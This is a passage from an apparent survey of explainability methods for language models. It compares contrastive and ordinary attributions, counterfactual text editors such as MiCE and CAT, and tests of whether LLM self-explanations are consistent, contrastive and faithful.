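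Names and pronouns had almost no effect on the choice between paralegal and composer, with a $\delta$ of 0.0002. The model may have given "composer" a very low probability for those biographies regardless, so the small effect doesn't show that the model makes no use of names and pronouns there.

### When contrastive and ordinary explanations come out alike

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether contrastive explanations differ from ordinary ones in practice, and whether they are closer to how people explain. They applied LRP, input-times-gradient and the gradient norm to RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes. One task used BIOS biographies from five medical professions, and another used encyclopedia entries on eight classes of animal. The table shows the range, across the three model sizes, of rank correlations between the contrastive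 and ordinary attributions.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professions | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Animals | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation were nearly the same, with a correlation above 0.99 on two sentiment datasets. Eberle and colleagues suggest that when there are only two classes, LRP already takes the other class into account.

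The way classifiers learn offers a more general reason. For each training text, the usual training procedure adjusts the weights of class $k$ in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These adjustments cancel out across the classes. If the weight vectors start out small, their sum therefore stays small, and with $K$ classes

$$w_{\text{fact}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_{\text{fact}} - w_k)$$

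An ordinary explanation of the fact's score is then roughly an average of the contrastive explanations against every class. With two classes, it is half of the only contrastive explanation, so the correlation is 1. With five or eight classes, the average still has a lot in common with each contrastive explanation.

T5 differs because it writes its answer as text, choosing among all the words in its vocabulary. Much of an ordinary explanation may then concern why the answer should be a profession at all, and the subtraction removes that part. This would also explain why Yin and Neubig saw clear benefits in next-word prediction. It does not explain why GPT-2, which had a standard classification layer, had lower correlations than RoBERTa.

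Individual explanations could still change in useful ways. In one nurse's biography, RoBERTa's top word was "worked" in the ordinary explanation and "abortion" in the contrastive one. The two kinds of explanation also differed more when the model was less certain, which is when a user is most likely to ask about the alternative. Eberle and colleagues caution that their classes may have been too few and too distinct, and that tasks with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results.

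They also asked people to highlight the words that explained the profession in 100 biographies, with three annotators for each. One version of the question was "why is this person a surgeon?", and the other added "rather than a physician", or another foil. People highlighted eight words on average for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. For one surgeon, annotators dropped "medical degree", which a physician would have too. Yet annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one. The models' contrastive explanations were also no closer to the human highlights than the ordinary ones, and agreement differed by at most 0.06 in most cases.

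Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. People highlighted half as many words when explaining contrastively, a substantial change that Lipton's account predicts if people drop the causes that both cases share. The comparison with the models could not detect this change because it took exactly as many top words from the model as people had highlighted. Agreement with people is also a poor guide to faithfulness in this dataset, because the models gave weight to gendered words, which people did not highlight.

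### Rewriting the text until the class changes

An attribution can only score words that are already in the text, but a counterfactual edit can add new ones. The two approaches can also be combined. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2025) converts a change to a model's internal representation into an edited text, so that people can read how the change would appear in words.

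The best-known editor is MiCE, introduced in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020). MiCE first trains a T5 language model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. It makes the gaps by removing the words with the largest gradients for the classifier under study. To explain a prediction, it then masks part of the text, gives T5 the foil as the label, and runs the classifier on the results. It searches for a small share of words to mask, tries 15 fillings for each share, and keeps the three most promising texts for another round. It stops as soon as the classifier predicts the foil.

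Ross and colleagues measure success by the flip rate, the proportion of texts for which MiCE finds an edit that produces the foil. Edit size is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the original. Fluency is a language model's loss on the edited text divided by its loss on the original, so a value of 1 means the two are equally natural.

| Task | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
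| Film reviews, two classes | 100% | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six classes | 99.2% | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 0.33 | 0.98 |

On 76 film reviews that both people and MiCE edited, the human edits were slightly smaller (0.15 against 0.18). MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because people edit a text to change its meaning, whereas MiCE edits it to change the classifier's output.

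Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their "minimal" edits may change more than is needed to flip the label, so the edits don't meet the formal definition of a contrastive explanation, in which every change is necessary. A simple remedy would be to undo the changes one at a time and keep only the necessary ones. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review.

*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAT, which makes much smaller edits. CAT finds important words with integrated gradients, then uses BERT to suggest replacements for them or words to insert beside them. It scores each candidate on how strongly the classifier now favors another class, how fluent the text is and how few words have changed. It also runs 42 topic classifiers and gives higher scores to edits that clearly change at least one topic but not many. The user sees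 the edited text and the topics the edit added or removed.

| Texts | Flip rate, MiCE | Flip rate, CAT | Edit size, MiCE | Edit size, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 100% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Business reviews | 99% | 100% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 81% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Sentence pairs | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Some of CAT's advantage comes from an easier task, because it can accept whichever class is easiest to reach, while MiCE has to reach a particular foil. CAT therefore cannot answer a user who asks about a specific alternative. In two studies with 75 participants in total, people worked out a headline's predicted class more accurately from CAT's explanations than from those of MiCE or an older editor, GYC. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable, because researchers have tested their editors on different datasets, with different metrics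 and baselines, as *CEval* (2024) documents.

### Edits that flip the label for the wrong reason

These metrics measure little of an edit's quality, as the film review shows. Suppose an editor replaces "superb" in "the acting is superb but the plot drags" with one of three words that also have weights in the model.

| Replacement | Weights (positive, negative, neutral) | Total scores | Prediction |
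|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | −1.8, 2.0, −0.2 | −2.8, 3.8, 0.1 | negative |
| adequate | 0.2, −0.5, 1.5 | −0.8, 1.3, 1.8 | neutral |
| excellent | 1.9, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.4 | negative |

Each edit changes one of the eight words, so its size is 0.125, and each leaves a natural sentence. "Dreadful" and "adequate" are sensible edits for two different foils, and "adequate" changes the label to neutral, which no deletion could do. But "excellent", though it is praise, also flips the label to negative, because the positive class led by only 0.2 and "excellent" is slightly weaker than "superb". It scores as well as "dreadful" on flip rate, edit size and fluency.

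The edit with "excellent" still describes the model accurately. It shows that the prediction was nearly a tie, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "excellent" as criticism. Showing the scores before and after the edit would prevent that mistake.

A related objection is that an edit may work through an artefact, a quirk of the training data. In one enthusiastic film review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. To make a review negative, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would suggest, and inserted "1" and "4". So the classifier relied heavily on ratings, and sometimes apparently ignored the rest of the review. Because the classifier itself relies on this artefact, a developer would want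 an explanation to expose it.

Unnatural text is a more serious problem, because a classifier's response to nonsense may have little to do with its reasons for the original prediction. CAT changed the predicted class of the headline "Kazaa Owner Cheers File-Swapping Decision" from technology to sport by replacing "File" with "Salary". Chemmengath and colleagues infer that the classifier now takes Kazaa, a file-sharing service, for a sports team. They may be right, but the new headline makes little sense, and the classifier had to assign it some class. One check is to make the same replacement in other headlines. If "salary" regularly moves them towards sport, the edit shows something general about the classifier.

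Some editors generate text without using the classifier. Polyjuice, for example, is a GPT-2 model trained to produce variations such as negations and deletions. It was designed for several purposes besides explanation, and a user has to run the classifier afterwards to see which variations change the class. On long film reviews, the variations that changed the class had often lost most of the original text. Deleting that much may well change the class, but the user learns almost nothing about which part mattered.

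### Do similar texts get similar edits?

El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, adapted three tests to edited texts. Proximity compares the edit with real examples of the foil class:

$$P(x_{cf}) = \frac{d(x, x_{cf})}{\min_{x' \in X_{\text{foil}}} d(x, x')}$$

Here $x_{cf}$ is the edited text, $X_{\text{foil}}$ is the set of real texts in the foil class and $d$ is a distance between embeddings. A value of 0.2 means the distance from the original text to the edited text is a fifth of the distance from the original to the nearest real text in the foil class. The paper also describes proximity as the distance from the edited text to the nearest real example, a different quantity, so its scores need careful reading.

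Connectedness means that a chain of neighbouring texts, all with the foil's label, links the edited text to a real example. Without one, the edit may lie in an isolated region where the classifier's behaviour is arbitrary. Stability applies Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio to edits, comparing the distance between two edited texts with the distance between their originals.

El Zini and Awad ran Polyjuice and MiCE on 977 restaurant reviews. Under the strictest settings, only about half of the texts each editor produced were connected. The distance between edited texts rose roughly in line with the distance between the originals, with less scatter for Polyjuice. When they replaced words in the reviews with similar ones, Polyjuice's edits also changed less than MiCE's. They conclude that Polyjuice is more stable and attribute this to its use of latent representations (vectors) rather than working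 directly with words.

Polyjuice had two advantages in this comparison. The distances came from embeddings by models such as GPT-2, on which Polyjuice is built. More importantly, Polyjuice ignores the classifier, so it can be stable without explaining the classifier's behaviour, like an explainer that returns fixed scores. MiCE has to respond to the classifier, but it samples its replacements at random, so some of its instability may be noise, as with LIME. *Explaining a Black Box Without a Black Box* also casts more doubt on latent representations. It compared editors that use them with editors that simply add, remove or replace words, and found that for sentiment and fake news, latent representations could add complexity without a significant improvement.

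Another test needs no embeddings or second text. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, feed an editor its own output. Suppose that it replaces "superb" with "dreadful", which makes the review negative. Given the new review, it should need no more than one change to make it positive again, since putting "superb" back would do. If it changes three words instead, it has missed an edit that was two words smaller. For an editor $f$ and an edit distance $d$, the inconsistency is

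$$\mathrm{inc}(f, x) = \max\big(0,\; d(f(f(x)), f(x)) - d(f(x), x)\big)$$

Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the process and averaged the excess across rounds. They tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms to make a classifier err. The first four columns below give the average excess in words. The last two give the flip rate on film reviews, first for the original text and then after nine rounds of feedback.

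| Editor | Film reviews, 1 round | Film reviews, 9 rounds | Newsgroups, 1 round | Newsgroups, 9 rounds | Flip rate, original | Flip rate, 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 4.73 | 11.11 | 6.11 | 100% | 86% |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 87% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 62% | 79% |

MiCE did not maintain its perfect flip rate, so that rate had depended partly on the texts in the test set. MiCE also returned film reviews to their original class more easily than it moved them out of it. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that remnants of the original review pushed the classifier back toward that class. An excess of 0.86 words is small for an editor that typically changes 17% of a review, or 34 words in a 200-word review. The later excess of 4.73 words is more substantial.

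The newsgroup figures for MiCE are weaker evidence against it than they look, because the argument assumes that returning to the previous text would count as a success. That is true with two classes, but with more than two, MiCE may be aiming for a third class, in which case the previous text doesn't show how small the edit could have been. Filandrianos and colleagues also think that MiCE's need for a specific target probably explains its high score on the newsgroup data.

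A positive score proves that the editor missed a smaller edit, provided that the previous text was an acceptable answer, but a score of zero proves very little. An editor that replaced every positive review with "bad film" and every negative one with "good film" would make one large edit and then change a single word in each later round. Its inconsistency would be zero and its flip rate close to 100%, so these figures mean little unless the size of the first edit is reported with them.

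## Explanations that language models write in words

An explanation such as "positive, because the reviewer admires the acting" doesn't score the words in the review, so a tester can't compare two explanations by correlating or subtracting scores. Comparing their wording doesn't help either, because adding "not" can reverse an explanation's meaning, and a paraphrase can change most of the words without changing the meaning.

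Researchers have therefore changed the tests. To test consistency, some look for explanations that contradict each other, and others check whether an explanation correctly implies what the model will do with a related text. To test contrastivity, they ask the model how the text would have to change for it to answer differently, then make that change and see whether the answer changes.

### Explanations that contradict each other

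Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions between the explanations written by a model trained on e-SNLI. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and writes an explanation of how they are related. A separate network then chooses the label (implies, contradicts or neither) from the explanation alone.

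The search first turns one of the model's explanations into statements that contradict it. A program either removes a "not" or moves the content into a template typical of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to infer hypotheses from explanations, takes the premise and one of these statements and generates a new hypothesis that might lead the original model to give that statement as its explanation. The original model then explains the new pair, and the search succeeds if the explanation exactly matches any of the contradictory statements. For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model generated "Snowboarding is done outside" for one hypothesis and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another.

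The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations from 9,824 test examples, and 540 of the pairs were distinct. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of the distinct pairs and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82. At that rate, about 443 of the distinct pairs would be valid, or 4.5 per 100 test examples. A better search would probably find more, because this one missed every contradiction whose wording was not on its list. But the researchers looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

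A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that an explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers one question about a picture "because there is a dog in the image" and another "because there is no dog in the image". The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second, in which case both explanations are accurate. Something similar probably happened with the snowboarder. The label depends only on the explanation, and it changed from "implies" to "contradicts" when the explanation changed, so the false sentence was part of how the model reached its answer.

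### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation can mislead people about how a model will answer related questions, even if it doesn't contradict any other explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

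Chen and colleagues built a test on this idea, which they call counterfactual simulatability:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. A reader decides which answer the explanation implies for each question, or that it implies none.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's.

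Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. An explanation about meat in general covers more varied questions than one about pork.

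Suppose the explanation for the film review is that the reviewer admires the acting. A reader would then expect the model to label "the acting is excellent but the plot drags" positive too. The bag-of-words model predicts negative, so precision falls. A reader can't infer from the explanation how the model would label "the script is superb but the plot drags", so that review doesn't count towards precision, even though the model predicts positive.

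Readers often disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, when a model explained that monkeys don't outlive humans because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, some readers thought this settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, since one only has to compare lifespans, and others thought it didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore told readers to predict an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation and common knowledge. Agreement between readers was still only moderate on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.27 on a task in which the model picks the better of two replies, and GPT-4 replaced the human readers for that task.

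| Model and task | Precision, reasoning before the answer | Precision, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, yes/no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4, yes/no questions | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5, choice of reply | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, choice of reply | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over explanations written after it as a guide to the model. The precision figures have no baseline. A reader who knows the model's first answer might predict the next one well without an explanation.

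Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add this baseline. They compare a reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, this normalised simulatability gain is 0.08/0.25, or 32%. The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. These models judged moral dilemmas and short descriptions of patients, employees and other people. Five language models acted as readers. For the descriptions, the related inputs were real records that differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models helped the readers, with gains of 11% to 37%. Averaged across the models, the gain was 43% for predicting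 diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

Explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help other language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. In the same study, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of the difference may arise because the language models could decline to predict, whereas people had to guess. Even so, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on these yes/no questions, so it was a poor substitute for human readers.

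Accuracy also depends on how the related question differs from the original. In Hong and Roth's study, people given explanations were right 84% of the time when the new question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 40% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the original question.

### Training a model to match its explanations

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the idea behind the precision test to create training data. GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and wrote follow-up questions that the explanation could answer. Claude 2 then answered them, with instructions to stay consistent with the explanation. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on the resulting data.

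The share of follow-up answers that matched what the explanations implied rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven other datasets. When the follow-up only reworded the original question, the average across those seven rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, although the share fell slightly on one of them.

Training can raise this consistency score without changing the explanation. For example, one question was whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*. Both before and after training, the model correctly explained that the films came out in 2015 and 2014. The score still rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the trained model answered the related questions in line with those dates.

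The same process could make a model consistently wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the explanation "all birds can fly". To be consistent with it, a model would have to answer that penguins can fly. Average accuracy rose slightly when GPT-4 and Claude 2 produced the data, but when Llama 2 produced its own data for StrategyQA, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

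### Stable answers and stable explanations

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question but a different reason each time. It can also repeat the same reason when its answer changes. Tests that compare only the answers can't detect either problem.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure only the stability of answers. They reword a prompt several times and record the share of responses that give the most common answer. The average share for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after they removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it. But some of the initial disagreement came from the format of the answers, and greater stability didn't always mean greater accuracy. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers that included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while the smaller one answered "the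 largest planet is the sun" to six of ten rewordings.

Explanations also vary when the prompt stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this and not treat a single run as definitive. As with LIME, a tester should first measure how much the stated reasons vary on the unchanged text.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A language model can also try to produce counterfactual edits for its own decisions, without a separate editor such as MiCE. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question about a text, tried to rewrite the text so that its answer would change to a specified alternative, and then answered the question about the rewritten text in a new conversation. A rewrite is valid if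 this second answer is the specified one.

The table shows the percentage of valid rewrites for the four largest models. The numbers in brackets are the average sizes of the valid edits, as a percentage of the length of the longer text.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 94% (42) | 99% (72) | 98% (48) | 92% (49) |
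| Financial tweets, three classes | 88% (48) | 75% (51) | 82% (34) | 77% (35) |
| Sentence pairs, three classes | 87% (38) | 23% (40) | 84% (34) | 72% (34) |
| Income above $50,000, yes or no | 67% (9) | 100% (14) | 53% (5) | 34% (12) |
| Arithmetic problems | 13% (5) | 6% (5) | 0% | 3% (29) |

The film reviews were single sentences, so even a small change is a large percentage, but a 72% edit replaces most of the text. The arithmetic task was harder because the new answer had to be a particular number. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Failures like this may be due to poor arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge.

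The test must be run in a new conversation. When the earlier messages remained visible, validity rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small on arithmetic and from 67% to 99% for Llama 3.3 on income, probably because the models were influenced by the answer they had just tried to produce.

Nobody can check every possible edit to an ordinary text to find the smallest one that changes a model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features. In one task, a model had to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The other tasks concerned income and heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, and the researchers ran the model on all of them, so they knew exactly where its answers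 changed.

One study tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the prompt only asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models usually succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. o3 succeeded every time, but on house prices it overshot the smallest sufficient change by 42% of the greatest possible distance between two houses. When asked to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases.

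When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, average validity on the income task dropped from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the share of attempts that found the smallest sufficient change rose only from 2.9% to 14.9%.

Suppose a model predicts a price above $1.5 million only if the floor area is at least 4,000 square feet, and the house has 3,000. Enlarging it to 10,000 works, but shows the user only that the threshold is between 3,000 and 10,000. Enlarging it to 3,500 would be much more informative if it worked, but 3,500 is below the threshold, so a user who believed this explanation would get the threshold wrong.

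Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. The models seemed unable to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to in 30 samples of its written reasoning, and instructing it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions were not the main problem, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income prompt. Difficulty measuring distance was not the main problem either, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four houses every time in a separate test. Newer models may do better, since all seven date from 2025 or earlier.

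On ordinary text, larger models are much better at editing an input so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 3% for the 1B Llama model to 82% for the 70B one, and from 17% for the 1.5B Qwen model to 94% for the 72B one. The two largest models changed about 12% and 22% of the text.

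Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the words behind its answer and then change only those. The edits became smaller and more often fell on words that people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful, though their figures give that conclusion only mixed support. The success rate on film reviews fell to 83% for Qwen 72B but rose from 80% to 94% for Llama 8B, and the average over both tasks and all ten models hardly changed (62% without the extra step and 63% with it).

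A high success rate is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Any competent writer can turn a favourable review into a hostile one, and almost any sentiment classifier will then change its answer. A useful control is to test each model on edits written by another model. If those edits worked equally well, the success rate would reflect general knowledge of film reviews rather than self-knowledge.

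### Fluent, consistent and still untrue

An explanation can pass every consistency test and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "superb", and the test reviews contain that word exactly when they praise the acting. The classifier can then attribute every positive prediction to the acting without contradicting itself, and a reader who relies on that explanation will still predict its outputs correctly. Only a review with one feature but not the other, such as one that calls the music superb and the acting poor, can reveal that the explanation is false.

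The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, giving the principle that it shouldn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle was coherent, and a test that never swapped the sexes would have missed the inconsistency. Among the ten models for which the paper reports this figure, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to a wrong prediction.

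Judging how good an explanation sounds barely helps people spot such cases. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, people's plausibility ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that fluent rewriting did not always make explanations more useful for predicting a model's answers. Simple templates that presented the most important sentences worked substantially better.

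Experiments on the model are a better check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in a model's responses and edit the prompts to look for its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked what range of numbers a short program could return, and it answered wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's parameters were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested the limits of the range. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. This supports the explanation that the names had misled the model.

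Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to write explanations like those the agent had found. On new cases, these models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

It is unclear whether a model has any special knowledge of its own reasons. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations gave readers a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than explanations by other models that had chosen the same answer. But the other models were explaining their own choices, which they might have made for different reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of special knowledge in these two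 small models.

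## Can an explanation be both consistent and contrastive?

Consistency and contrastivity don't conflict once the tester specifies which class the explanations are for. Without that, they seem to conflict when a model puts two nearly identical texts in different classes. The explanations should be nearly the same because the texts are, but they should also differ because the classes do.

### A small edit that reverses the explanation

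Suppose "fine" replaces "superb" in the worked example, and its weights are 1.8 for positive, −0.9 for negative and 0.1 for neutral. The total scores become 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, so the prediction changes to negative, although the probability of positive falls only from 42% to 36%. The table compares the exact attributions before and after the edit, pairing "fine" with "superb".

| Class explained | Before | After | Cosine |
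|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (2.0, −0.2, −0.8) | (1.8, −0.2, −0.8) | 0.999 |
| Negative | (−1.0, 0.3, 1.5) | (−0.9, 0.3, 1.5) | 0.999 |
| Whichever class the model predicts | (2.0, −0.2, −0.8) | (−0.9, 0.3, 1.5) | −0.80 |

The explanation for each class hardly moves. The last row reverses because the question has changed from "why positive?" to "why negative?".

The same thing happens with any explainer that has both properties. Write $a_c(x)$ for the attribution of text $x$ with target class $c$, and suppose that a small edit turns $x$ into $x'$ and moves the prediction from $P$ to $Q$. The change in the explanation of the predicted class then has two parts:

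$$a_Q(x') - a_P(x) = \big[a_Q(x') - a_Q(x)\big] + \big[a_Q(x) - a_P(x)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two texts for the same class, and it is small if the explainer is consistent. The second compares two classes for the same text, and it is large if the explainer is contrastive. In the example, their lengths are 0.1 and 3.8, and the total change has length 3.7. An explainer whose output did not jump at this boundary would lack one of the two properties.

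A consistency test should therefore fix the target class and vary the text, as Atanasova and colleagues did, and a contrastivity test should do the reverse. Bhatt and colleagues avoid the false alarm differently, by comparing only texts with the same prediction, but this discards the borderline cases, where people have most reason to ask why the model chose one class over another. With a fixed target class, a tester can keep a pair of texts with different predictions, as long as the edit barely changes the class scores.

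Explanations with a stated foil behave the same way. The answer to "why positive rather than negative?" is (3.0, −0.5, −2.3) before the edit and (2.7, −0.5, −2.3) after it, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.999. Only the total changes sign, from 0.2 to −0.1, which correctly shows that the model now slightly favours negative. If the software always makes the predicted class the fact and the runner-up the foil, every attribution changes sign after the edit, even though the comparison between the two classes is almost the same. Keeping the classes in a fixed order would prevent this.

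Random error creates a more practical tension, because subtracting two attributions removes what the classes share but not the noise. Suppose a classifier gives "team" a weight of 2.0 for both hockey and baseball, and gives "ice" 0.5 for hockey and 0.2 for baseball. An explainer whose scores have a standard error of 0.1 will rank "team" above "ice" for hockey on almost every run. In the contrastive explanation, the true scores are 0 for "team" and 0.3 for "ice". If the errors are independent, the difference between these scores has a standard error of 0.2, so about 7% of runs will rank the words in the wrong order. Using the same random deletions for both classes should help, because some of the errors then cancel.

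### Passing both tests without using the model

An explanation can score high on both tests and still not describe the model. An explainer that gives each class its own fixed list of words, with no words shared between lists, would score perfectly on both.

Users would soon notice that such an explainer ignores the text, but the flaw in a sentiment dictionary would be harder to spot. Suppose the dictionary gives words of praise a score of 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, reverses those scores for words of criticism, and gives every other word zero. The table compares it with the exact attributions on the example's three weighted words. The last column shows the average error in predicting how much deleting a word lowers the model's positive and negative scores.

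| Explainer | Cosine, "superb" and "fine" texts, positive class | Cosine, positive and negative classes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attributions | 0.999 | −0.82 | 0 |
| A score of 1 for every word | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Sentiment dictionary | 1 | −1 | 0.37 |

The dictionary beats the exact attributions on both tests without ever running the classifier. Most readers would find its explanations plausible as well.

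Both tests therefore need a faithfulness check, such as deleting words and measuring the change in each class's score. Even this check can be too easy to pass. The dictionary's error is fairly small because the bag-of-words model happens to weight "superb" and "drags" as people would expect. On the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, a dictionary of religious vocabulary would give "Posting" a score of zero, and deleting the word would reveal the error. So the check should include models known to rely on features people wouldn't expect.

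A tester can also combine the two comparisons by checking whether a text's explanation for one class is closer to a paraphrase's explanation for that class than to the text's own explanation for another class. The exact attributions pass, scoring 0.999 with the paraphrase and −0.82 with the other class. Constant scores and attention weights fail because they don't change with the class. A correct explainer can also fail if two classes really depend on the same words, while the dictionary still passes.

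*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* uses a "prediction-saliency correlation" to evaluate both the sensitivity and the robustness of heatmaps for medical images. In principle, this measure penalises a heatmap that changes when the prediction doesn't, as well as one that stays the same when the prediction changes. The dictionary would do badly wherever the model's scores changed for reasons not in the dictionary.

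### Six explainers on the same models

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, measured consistency and contrastivity for the same six explainers. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews in two classes and 31,016 tweets in three, and trained five models of increasing size: TinyBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge.

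They use "robustness" to mean consistency between similar texts. To measure it, they edit a text, for example by masking words or replacing them with synonyms, and average the absolute change in the words' scores. They measure contrastivity as the KL divergence between the word scores for different classes. They use "consistency" to mean consistency across models. A fourth measure compares each explainer's ranking of the words with rankings by three machine learning experts, on 100 texts from each dataset. The table shows the results for DeBERTa on film reviews.

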